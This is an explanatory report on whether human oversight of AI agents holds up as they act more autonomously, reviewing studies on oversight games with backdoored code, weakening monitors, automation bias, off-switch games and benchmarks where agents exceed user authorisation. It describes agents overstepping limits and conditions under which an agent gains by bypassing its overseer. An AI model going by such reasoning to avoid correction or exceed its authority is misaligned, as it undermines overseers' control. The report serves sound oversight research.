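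| Game | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating as general ability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises faster | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | rises | stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | rises slowly | rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

The 400-point gap here is in general ability. It means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

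These estimates assume a favourable arrangement called nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each worked 80% of the time would all succeed only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result for each game, and the Guards still usually lost in three of the four games. The success rates fell further with wider gaps.

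Debate is not much of an exception, because its 51.7% success rate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. It is encouraging, though, that stronger judges do better in Debate while stronger debaters don't become more deceptive. Wargames has a similar pattern but the lowest success rate of all, because the Houdini starts so far ahead. We therefore need to know how far behind overseers began as well as whether they are improving.

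In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis succeeded more often because their backdoored programs more often worked as intended. Among the backdoors that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to fool the Guard, so the result is less alarming than the higher success rate suggests.

These are the most direct measurements of how oversight changes with a gap in capability, but I wouldn't read the percentages as forecasts. The overseers were language models rather than people, the Houdinis were following instructions to misbehave, and people could often spot the backdoors easily. The experiments also measure a gap in capability rather than autonomy, and they date from early 2025, so newer models may have different strengths.

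Engels and colleagues also suggest converting a failure rate into a length of time. If oversight faces a serious test at regular intervals, each with probability p of a permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control after n tests is (1 − p)^n. With a 1% risk every month, that chance would fall to one half after 69 months, a little under six years. This "half-life" makes a small risk easier to understand and shows why the frequency of the tests matters as much as p. But the calculation assumes that p stays the same and that one month's result doesn't affect the next, although people would surely learn something from a near miss.

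### When oversight counts as a cost

Chan and colleagues treat achieved oversight as something that narrows a gap. A newer measure treats human involvement as a burden. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, are interested in personal agents that act for someone over long periods, and they want to know how much work such an agent really saves. Their *Agentic Oversight Index* is

AOI = U − λP

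U is the value the agent delivers minus its running costs, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. P is how much work people do to oversee the agent, relative to the work of doing the task without one. In one suggested version, P combines how often people intervene, how long they supervise, how hard their decisions are and how much auditing they must do. P is 0 if the agent needs no oversight, 1 if overseeing it is as much work as doing the task by hand, and more than 1 if overseeing it is more work than that. λ is the weight given to P.

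Suppose the payroll agent has U = 0.8 and P = 0.5, and λ is 0.5. Its score is 0.55. If the engineers stop most of their reviews, P might fall to 0.1. Even if more mistakes then reduce U to 0.7, the score rises to 0.65. Dropping the reviews would lower the score only if U fell by more than 0.2.

The formula is a reasonable measure of convenience because it accounts for the time an agent wastes by asking about trivial details, which ordinary benchmarks ignore. Wu and colleagues also want users to keep the authority to revise goals and revoke delegation at every stage, but the formula doesn't measure that authority. It would give the same score to an agent that its user can stop instantly and one that nobody can stop, if both delivered the same value and took up the same amount of attention.

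Wu and colleagues describe P as the work *needed* to supervise an agent, which should fall only when the agent becomes more reliable or the tools improve. But the intervention counts and supervision times used to measure it record the work people *did*, which also falls when they get bored. The index therefore doesn't distinguish a fall in demand for oversight from a fall in achieved oversight, whereas the oversight gap does.

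The rescaling also obscures differences between large losses. Wu and colleagues deliberately let the score fall without limit as human workload increases, but U can never go below −1. An agent whose average net loss is three times the reference scale has a U of about −0.995, and an agent with losses a hundred times greater has a U of almost exactly −1. With λ at 0.5, the more harmful agent could make up the difference by reducing its oversight burden by one hundredth of the work of doing the task by hand. The index is therefore a poor guide wherever a mistake could be disastrous.

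### Would a single number be enough?

People who know they will be judged by one number can usually find an easy way to improve it. Measures of balance are quite vulnerable to this because most record something that accompanies good control rather than control itself.

| Measure | How to improve it without improving control | A check that would reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | spend less time understanding each agent's work | planted faults |
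| User's share of decisions | ask the user about many trivial choices | weight decisions by their stakes |
| Review time | leave the agent's log open on the screen | planted faults |
| Defects after release | look for fewer defects, or define them narrowly | an outsider checks a random sample |
| Subversion incidents | use a weaker monitor, or call incidents misunderstandings | outsiders plant misbehaviour |
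| Permission list | require approval and then approve everything | compare the list with logs and planted faults |
| Monitoring coverage | use a monitor that hardly ever blocks anything | publish its detection rate and false alarms |
| Guard's success rate | test it against weak attackers | let outsiders choose the attackers |
| Agentic Oversight Index | skip necessary reviews | measure how much review each task needs |

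The oversight gap is hard to use as a single measure of the balance because, although it subtracts one side from the other, it has no natural unit. Measuring it in hours of review works in a simple example only because every fix there needs the same 15 minutes of attention. An extra hour spent checking spelling corrections does not make up for a missing hour of checking bank details.

Money is a better unit for frequent mistakes that people can repair. If each of the 93 autumn defects in the payroll example cost $200 to fix, the total would be $18,600 a month, up from $3,200 in spring. The company could track this figure, subtract the cost of oversight from what the agents saved, and decide sensibly how many engineers to assign to review. An outsider should choose the sample of changes and the definition of a defect, since both are easy to adjust.

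The same calculation fails for rare disasters. Suppose there is also one chance in 10,000 each month that the agents send everyone's wages to the wrong accounts, at a cost of $100 million. The average cost is $10,000 a month, which looks like a smaller problem than the routine defects, but one such accident could destroy the company. The company also could not learn the real probability from its records. After two years without such an accident, the monthly chance could still be as high as about 12%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The company would learn more from checking whether the agents can make irreversible payments and how quickly someone can stop them.

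## Does human oversight hold up as machines act more on their own?

The evidence up to December 2026 suggests that oversight often weakens. As machines do more of the work, people review a smaller share of it, comment on it less, and accept the machine's judgment more than they realise. Few studies have measured harm, so it is much less clear whether more of it gets through as a result.

### A trial with 50 analysts

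*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial of the common assumption that an expert working with an agent still makes the decisions that matter, while the agent writes the code and runs the numbers. Anthropic summarises the trial in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). The researchers recruited 50 professionals who practise causal inference, using data to work out what causes what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code estimating how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

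*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices the participants faced, none with a single right answer. They could measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs. They could assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme, and could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. They also had to choose between two standard ways of comparing farms, one of which looks at how results changed over time.

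For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, not to falsify anything, and to give way if the data clearly supported the other. Participants didn't know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

The participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant the agent had no influence. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Since the coin flips were random, the participants and the agent can't have agreed so often just because both had spotted the better option.

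In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even participants who already had an opinion switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them.

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

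The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. The agent's preference there shifted people's choices by an estimated 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so its result deserves less weight than the 86%.

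*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the trial's limitations. It used a single task with synthetic data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis, and all were new to the subject. This may have made them unusually easy to sway, though it is common at work. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who relies too much on an agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language.

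The most important limitation is that the researchers told the agent to argue for one side. An ordinary agent might present both options, and people might then follow it less. But an ordinary agent isn't neutral either. When it had no assigned preference, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of test runs.

### What an approval proves

Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. Someone with no view of her own can reasonably accept a good argument. The trial therefore doesn't show that these analysts would have missed an error, and signal detection measures don't apply to it because there was no error to detect. The earlier experiment in which programmers missed most of the planted faults is better evidence of whether people miss errors.

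The trial does show that a person's approval is weak evidence that she made the decision herself. Suppose the law is unclear on whether a night shift that ends on a public holiday earns holiday pay. The payroll agent recommends the cheaper reading, and an engineer agrees and approves the fix. A colleague who checks the code will find nothing wrong, yet thousands of workers will be paid less because of a choice that nobody at the company really considered. Cornelißen makes the same point about software design, where reviewing only for mistakes can't reveal a one-sided choice.

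This affects people's ability to set a system's goals, which is half of human control. It is also a reason to be less reassured by Anthropic's finding that users make most of the planning decisions, because a user who adopts the agent's suggestion in her own words could easily be logged as the person who decided.

The 91% figure is also worrying because, if hundreds of analysts use the same agent and it nearly always leans the same way, their reports will lean that way too, whereas one analyst's odd preferences affect only her own reports. A second analyst using the same agent also won't provide much of an independent check.

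Asking people how much the AI agent influenced them is unlikely to help. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave property agents and students listings with manipulated prices. Both groups' valuations followed those prices equally closely. The students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, but the professionals mostly denied it.

### Automation bias, vigilance and skill

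The property agents' mistake is called anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their own answer toward it. It is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to notice problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. Error rates were around 55%, even though the pilots had the information they needed to catch the automation's mistakes.

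Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from this. The Transmitter also describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks possible cancers. With the software, the six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers. Six is a very small group, but the result is plausible because skilled readers find more cancers unaided, so their accuracy would drop more if they treated unmarked images as safe.

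People can also miss faults because their attention lapses, even if they don't particularly trust the machine. If the payroll agent makes one serious mistake in 500 fixes and an engineer reads 20 fixes a day, she will see a serious mistake about once every five weeks. She will find it very hard to read the other 499 as though each might be the bad one. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users faced with repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users also have their own work to finish, and every careful check delays it.

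Automation also erodes operators' skills, but more slowly. Mitchell and colleagues trace this idea to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. The more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about the system's current state. Operators then handle only the rare and difficult cases, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

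Colonoscopy provides one of the few direct measurements of how people perform without AI after they have started working with it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the months before the introduction and 22.4% in the months after, a drop of about a fifth.

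The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain some of the drop. It also covered only a few months, and a longer study might find that the doctors recovered or got worse. Still, these were experienced doctors, and a decline this large is a serious problem whenever the AI is unavailable or wrong.

The World Economic Forum article concludes that better AI can make oversight weaker, and that oversight should be judged by whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. This test is too strict, because checking is often easier than doing. An engineer who could no longer write the tax calculation herself would still notice if everyone's pay halved overnight. The test better suits the article's example of a lawyer who reviews contracts drafted by AI, since noticing that a clause is missing probably takes experience of writing contracts.

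### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because current agents push people into passive monitoring, which wears down the attention, judgment and specialist skill that good monitoring requires. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

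They also describe a feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and may train the next version on them. If a tired engineer approves fixes that come with a fluent, confident summary, training then favours agents that write such summaries, which makes it even easier for a tired engineer to approve the next fix.

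Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons why people may not learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. The first is that a search engine only returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The second is that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. The second reason is stronger, because habits that work for one model may be wrong for the next.

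Another objection is that people won't need to watch agents closely once training has made the agents reliable enough. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated such reliability, and that training on human feedback works badly if the people giving feedback have stopped judging carefully. The first point could become outdated, but the second would still matter because careless approvals would make an agent look more reliable than it is.

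The evidence that oversight is often poor is much stronger than the evidence that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. The analysts' trial lasted an hour per person, so it can't show a decline over time. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts of boredom and on a study of brain activity in people who used a language model to write essays, a task quite different from supervising an agent. The colonoscopy study shows a change over time, but its doctors were still doing the examinations themselves. No study here follows the same overseers of AI agents for a year and tests them along the way, so the feedback loop remains a hypothesis.

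### Twice the output and less review

The best long-term evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a bundle of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before it is merged into the product. Output had roughly doubled by the tenth month, when the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

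| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, partly because more developers were active, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterwards. At the rates in the table, people reviewed 89 of the first 100 and about 211 of the later 310, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

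Reviewers seem to have checked AI-authored pull requests no less carefully than others. Compared with other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. The problem was mostly volume. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

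Despite all this, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier ones fell slightly. Automated review may have caught the faults that people no longer looked for. Or human review may never have caught many serious faults, so the company lost little by doing less of it. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right, but either would be good news for companies that want to give agents more autonomy.

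But the revert rate is a weak test of review. Developers have to notice a fault before they can revert the change that caused it, and they often fix it with a new change instead. If the payroll agent miscalculated pension contributions, it might take months for anyone to notice, and by then the engineers would probably patch the code. Weaker review could even lower the revert rate for a while by leaving faults undiscovered. The rate also doesn't measure how serious the faults were, and because the total number of changes grew, a stable rate still meant more reverts, about 40% more per developer.

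He and colleagues recognise most of these problems and also looked at bug fixes. In the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) than to open a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers couldn't check whether the fixes concerned the same code. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but that problems could still emerge more slowly, which seems right. Human review clearly did not keep pace with the agents. Oversight as a whole may have, depending on how good the automated reviewers were, which the study didn't measure.

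The company had generous AI budgets and a public target, so the shift may have been unusually large there. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar but smaller shift across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that had no traces of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46% for the rest. The decline in comments on pull requests without traces may mean that busy reviewers were reading everything less closely, or that many of these also contained AI-written code.

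*On Autopilot?* (2026) studied pull requests (proposed code changes) that people made with AI in open-source projects. Those from people who don't usually maintain that part of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although one would expect maintainers to check outsiders' work most closely. Most of the pull requests made with AI closed without any explicit review.

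### Machine monitors

Companies increasingly use monitors, often AI models themselves, to check AI agents' work when people lack the attention to do so. A monitor can read every action an agent takes and the reasoning text the agent writes while planning, and can block an action or pass it to a person. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains how this can prevent harm, but warns that many of the techniques are new and have poorly understood limits.

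Monitoring may also be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

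A company's own monitoring can also have gaps. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported weaknesses in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents, including that it did not cover some training runs. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

Monitors are still useful despite these problems, and relying on human review instead may be worse. In Anthropic's Claude Code figures, cited earlier, an automated check caught 89% of dangerous commands and human review caught 13.6%. If their misses were independent, using both would catch about 90.5%, only 1.5 percentage points more than the automated check alone. For this kind of fault, a company would gain far more by improving the automated check than by asking people to approve commands more often.

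But if people relax because a monitor is running, their failures and the monitor's are not independent. An engineer who sees only the few cases a monitor flags also gets less practice with ordinary ones, so she will have trouble judging whether the monitor has started to miss things. A monitor that looks for dangerous commands wouldn't flag the cheaper reading of the holiday-pay rule either.

### Tools and experience

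Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the argument that better tools will solve the problem. Explanations and detailed logs help people who have time to use them. But they can also make oversight worse, because an explanation may be wrong and may lead the reader to adopt the agent's view before forming her own. Something similar happened in the analysts' trial, where the agent influenced people by giving good reasons for only one option.

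Experience seems to help in some ways. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new ones, which suggests that at least some of them are still watching. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 coding sessions, success depended on how well people understood the problem, not on whether they had trained as programmers. A payroll specialist who can't code might direct the agent better than a programmer who doesn't know overtime law.

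This is good evidence that human knowledge still matters, but a session can succeed without good supervision, since a user could easily accept the agent's choices without thinking and still get a result that works. The analysts in the trial also produced usable work, and they were trained in the kind of analysis they were doing.

The skills that people need may be changing, too. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) draws on cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that developed in the 1980s around computer-controlled systems. One of the field's main ideas is that automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it. An engineer who writes less code may get worse at writing it but better at specifying what it should do or deciding which fixes are worth her time. Studies that test only how well she writes code would miss any improvement in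 these other skills.

Attention is harder to replace than skill. Hochstein points out that Anthropic's study of its own workforce describes idle agents as a challenge but doesn't address whether keeping them busy matters to the business. An agent waiting for an answer is a much smaller problem than an engineer who approves requests unread to keep it working. The payroll company could accept some delay on decisions about people's wages and let the agent correct spelling without waiting. Better design could make the remaining checks easier to do well.

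## How can systems be designed to keep people in control?

People can't check everything an agent does, so most designs try to save human attention for the decisions that matter. Some rely on the agent to recognise those decisions and ask a person. Others set external limits that apply whether or not the agent asks. These limits are more dependable, but they can't prevent every mistake, so a company will usually need both approaches.

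### When should an agent ask?

A system with *adjustable autonomy* varies its own autonomy as it works, making some decisions itself and handing others to people. The main problem is when to hand over. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe several earlier answers. An agent could hand over a decision whenever it is uncertain, whenever a mistake could do serious harm, or whenever the expected result of handing over is better than that of acting alone. The last rule, which they credit to Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), is the most useful because it accounts for both how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be.

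In its simplest form, the agent asks if

chance of error × loss from an error > cost of asking

Suppose a wrong payroll fix by an AI agent costs $500 on average, and asking an engineer first takes $4 of the engineer's time. If the agent has a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected loss from going ahead is $10, which is more than $4, so it should ask. The break-even point is a 0.8% chance of error (4/500), below which the agent should go ahead. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this cut-off is the only one that minimises expected cost, provided the agent's estimates of its own accuracy are right.

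If the agent underestimates its risk, the rule gives the wrong answer. An agent that puts a 2% risk at 0.5% calculates an expected loss of only $2.50, so it doesn't ask. Each such fix costs $10 on average instead of the $4 for asking, so a thousand of them waste $6,000. An agent that overestimates its risk wastes the engineers' time by asking when it doesn't need to.

Language models often misjudge their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models, all fairly small or old by now, make predictions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, then choose between acting on the prediction and passing it to a person. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. They also differed in how much risk they accepted. Some would act on predictions that were right little more than half the time, while others usually left the decision to a person even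 when their predictions were over 90% accurate. The researchers trained one model to work out the expected costs step by step. It then chose correctly almost every time when its instructions included the prediction's accuracy, and about 84% of the time when they didn't.

A payroll agent will rarely have such a figure, and distinguishing a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk is probably harder than any task in this experiment. The company would do better to estimate the risk using the defect rate of similar past fixes, if it has enough of them.

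The rule also assumes that the person asked gives the right answer. If the engineer catches only 60% of bad fixes, asking about a 2% risk saves $6 instead of $10, and the break-even risk rises to about 1.3%. Asking saves nothing if she answers without reading.

A person's time becomes scarcer as more agents compete for it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes an experiment in which purchasing agents share one simulated human. Each agent must choose the cheapest supplier that can deliver by a deadline it hasn't been told, and it can search a set of documents for the deadline or ask the human. The option to search matters in practice because agents shouldn't take up people's attention with questions they can answer by reading.

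People don't always answer when a system asks them for a decision. Scerri and colleagues built assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group, which used them for over six months. In an early version, each assistant had to commit either to deciding alone or to waiting for its user. This failed badly because one person who didn't reply could hold up a whole team. In the later version, an assistant planned a sequence of steps. It could ask its user, postpone the meeting to gain time, and decide for itself if there was still no reply. Deciding without a reply is fine for a meeting, but not for a change to someone's bank details. Users also wanted to be sure that certain decisions would always come to them, so the researchers let them set constraints that the assistant could not override.

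### The Oversight Game

An agent that can identify when it should ask a human may still do better, by its own measure of success, if it doesn't ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies when this puts the agent at odds with the human. At each step, the agent chooses to *play* (act alone) or *ask*, and at the same time the human chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The human can replace the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. So if the payroll agent plays, the fix goes out even if the engineer oversees.

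Their main theorem is that, if two conditions hold, the human can't end up worse off when an agent stops asking in one kind of situation because it gains by acting alone.

One condition is that the game is a *Markov potential game*. This means there is a single shared score, Φ, and whenever either player changes their own behaviour, the value to that player changes by exactly as much as Φ. It follows that

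value to the agent = Φ + A

value to the human = Φ + B

where A depends only on what the human does and B only on what the agent does. The other condition, which Overman and Bayati call the *ask-burden* assumption, is that B doesn't fall when the agent asks less.

The human's behaviour hasn't changed, so A stays the same and the agent's whole gain must come from Φ. The human receives the same gain in Φ, plus a change in B that is zero or positive.

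The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human identical rewards. Overman and Bayati do this with shared penalties that are large for unsafe actions and small for asking and overseeing. But the theorem is then almost trivial, because anything that benefits the agent also benefits the human. A designer can train an agent on such a reward but can't choose what the engineer cares about, and the engineer may want to go home on time while the company's customers want correct payslips. The ask-burden assumption also fails if being asked itself benefits the human, for instance by keeping her in practice. This is quite plausible, given the evidence that automation erodes skills.

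Overman and Bayati also prove weaker versions for rewards that are roughly the same. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, an agent that gains by asking less can cost the human at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to the next step relative to the current one. With κ at $1 and γ at 0.99, this limit is $400, which isn't very reassuring when a wrong fix costs $500.

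Their experiments are more encouraging. In one, a simulated agent had learned a route that now ran through lava. The overseer didn't know the way to the goal and could only swap a dangerous move for a random safe one, yet after training the pair reached the goal without touching the lava. An overseer may therefore be useful without being better at the task than the agent. Another experiment used 144 office and household scenarios, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions were unclear. After training, the agent consulted the human at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. But a language model played the human, so the experiment didn't test the effects of boredom or fatigue.

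The biggest weakness in how Overman and Bayati's model handles human control is that nobody can override an agent once it chooses to act without asking. They designed it this way to isolate an agent's reasons for deferring to people. But a payroll company that could stop its agent only with the agent's cooperation would not really control it.

### Why would an agent accept being switched off?

*The Oversight Game* builds on a result from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the 2016 game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

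Suppose the payroll agent estimates a 90% chance that a fix is worth $100 to the company and a 10% chance that it does $500 of damage. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $500 = $40 on average. If the engineer always knows which case it is, waiting for her is worth $90, because she allows the good fix and stops the bad one. The agent therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone. More generally, if U is the value of the action to the human, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting or switching off without her. Waiting is strictly better when the agent is uncertain whether the action is good or bad, and no better when it is certain.

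This reason to defer is weaker if the human makes mistakes. If the engineer gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, waiting is worth $62, still more than $40. Once she is wrong more than about 36% of the time, the agent does better by acting without waiting for her answer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

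Overconfidence is more dangerous. If the agent is 99.9% sure that the fix is good, it values acting at $99.40. Waiting for an engineer who is wrong only 1% of the time is worth about $98.90, so the agent bypasses her. If its confidence is misplaced, it bypasses her when it most needs correcting. Making an agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because an agent with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent the real uncertainty accurately, but this runs into the same calibration problem that undermines the asking rule.

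The original result also depends on the human knowing everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that even a fully cooperative agent may do best not to defer to a perfectly rational human. In their example, an agent has code for deleting files, but only the human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the agent knows which one the code suits. The average payoff is 1 if the agent always waits, and 1.75 if it runs old-system code at once and asks only about new-system code. This is because old-system code does little harm on the wrong computer, whereas new-system code could crash it.

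Garber and colleagues show that if the agent can tell the human everything it has observed, leaving the decision to her is optimal again. This is a good reason for the payroll agent to show engineers its evidence rather than a note that says "calculation update". But partial communication sometimes makes an agent defer less, so a slightly better summary may not help.

All these results describe agents that calculate what is best for a human. Current language models don't necessarily work that way, so their behavior when nothing stops them is worth examining.

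### How often agents exceed their authority

In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina published a test of whether agents stay within what their users have authorised. For the paper, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, they collected 44 real cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised, and developed them into 286 tasks. In one task, a user asks why a program won't compile and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent finds the answer, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply that contains sensitive code.

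The researchers ran the tasks with four models, three agent frameworks and two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 configurations. They overstepped about as often in runs where they completed the task (19.1%), and more reasoning made almost no difference. On matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so defences against attackers would not solve the problem.

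Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often than those that didn't, but their rate was still high (14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6%). Asking may well have helped, but the agents chose when to ask, so the difference could also reflect the tasks or the caution of particular models.

Zhang and colleagues go too far in writing that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They built the tasks from known failures and included some pressure to overstep. *SNARE* (2026) reports a very similar rate of 19.51% for coding agents, but its scenarios were also designed to bring out this behaviour, so neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary work. However, Zhang and colleagues may have missed some forbidden actions, because they counted only those they had listed in advance.

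Clear instructions help keep an agent within its limits. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code never overstepped in scenarios that stated what it was allowed to do. When they removed that statement, the rate of overstepping rose to 17.1%. The payroll company should write down its agent's limits, which takes little effort, but no list can cover everything an agent shouldn't do. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) interprets the result as a sign that the agent was matching the wording rather than working out the limits of its task. It also reports that Qu and colleagues found much more overstepping in permissive agent frameworks than in one that asks before continuing.

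Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so their study doesn't test whether outside enforcement works, but it makes a strong case for trying it. If roughly a fifth of runs go wrong under pressure when only the agent's judgment can prevent a forbidden action, a company shouldn't rely on that judgment for anything it can block by other means.

### Narrow permissions

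Ordinary software outside the model can enforce a limit by refusing any action that breaks it, whatever the agent has concluded. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing an application's permitted behaviour and human checkpoints into a specification. Separate software then checks the agents' interactions against it, rather than relying on the agents to restrain themselves. Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype demonstrates some of the main mechanisms. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists keeping an agent's privileges to a minimum through controls outside the model among the compliance challenges that agents raise.

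The payroll agent's account might let it read the code, write to a test copy of the database and submit releases. It would have no access to bank details, to its own permissions or to the undo button. If a bank account number looked wrong to the agent, it could report the problem but not change the number.

Exceptions need to be narrow as well. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 on a booking and finds a price of $120. The agent can't treat $120 as close enough. The user must see the proposed action, the current price, the $20 excess and exactly what the approval would cover, then explicitly raise the limit for that booking. If the approval screen showed only "Continue?", the user wouldn't know what she was approving.

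Permissions can't stop an agent from misusing a power it needs for its job. For example, an agent allowed to release tax fixes can release a wrong one. For these actions, the company needs checkpoints or a way to undo the damage.

### Checkpoints and held actions

A checkpoint stops an agent before certain actions until a person approves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one whenever the agent's estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. As already described, an overconfident agent will pass the confidence test. But ordinary software can check the other two conditions, so a payroll agent would have to stop before sending a payment, however high its confidence.

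Someone still has to classify the actions beforehand, and mistakes are easy to make. For example, a release that starts a payment run isn't fully reversible, so the company should classify each action by all its effects, not just its immediate one.

A company must also decide what happens if nobody replies to a request for approval. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes a design in which a step waits for a person when its side effects exceed a threshold, and the system cancels the step if no answer arrives in time. Cancelling is the right default for a change of bank details. But cancelling the monthly payment run could leave everyone unpaid, so the company would do better to call a second engineer.

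An agent can work on other tasks while it waits for approval. Under the approval scheme in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves the blocked action with all its details and sends a request to the approver while the agent carries on. Once the approver agrees, the action resumes from where it stopped, with the same details. The payroll agent could correct spelling while a change to holiday pay awaits approval. This removes much of the pressure to approve requests quickly just to keep an agent busy.

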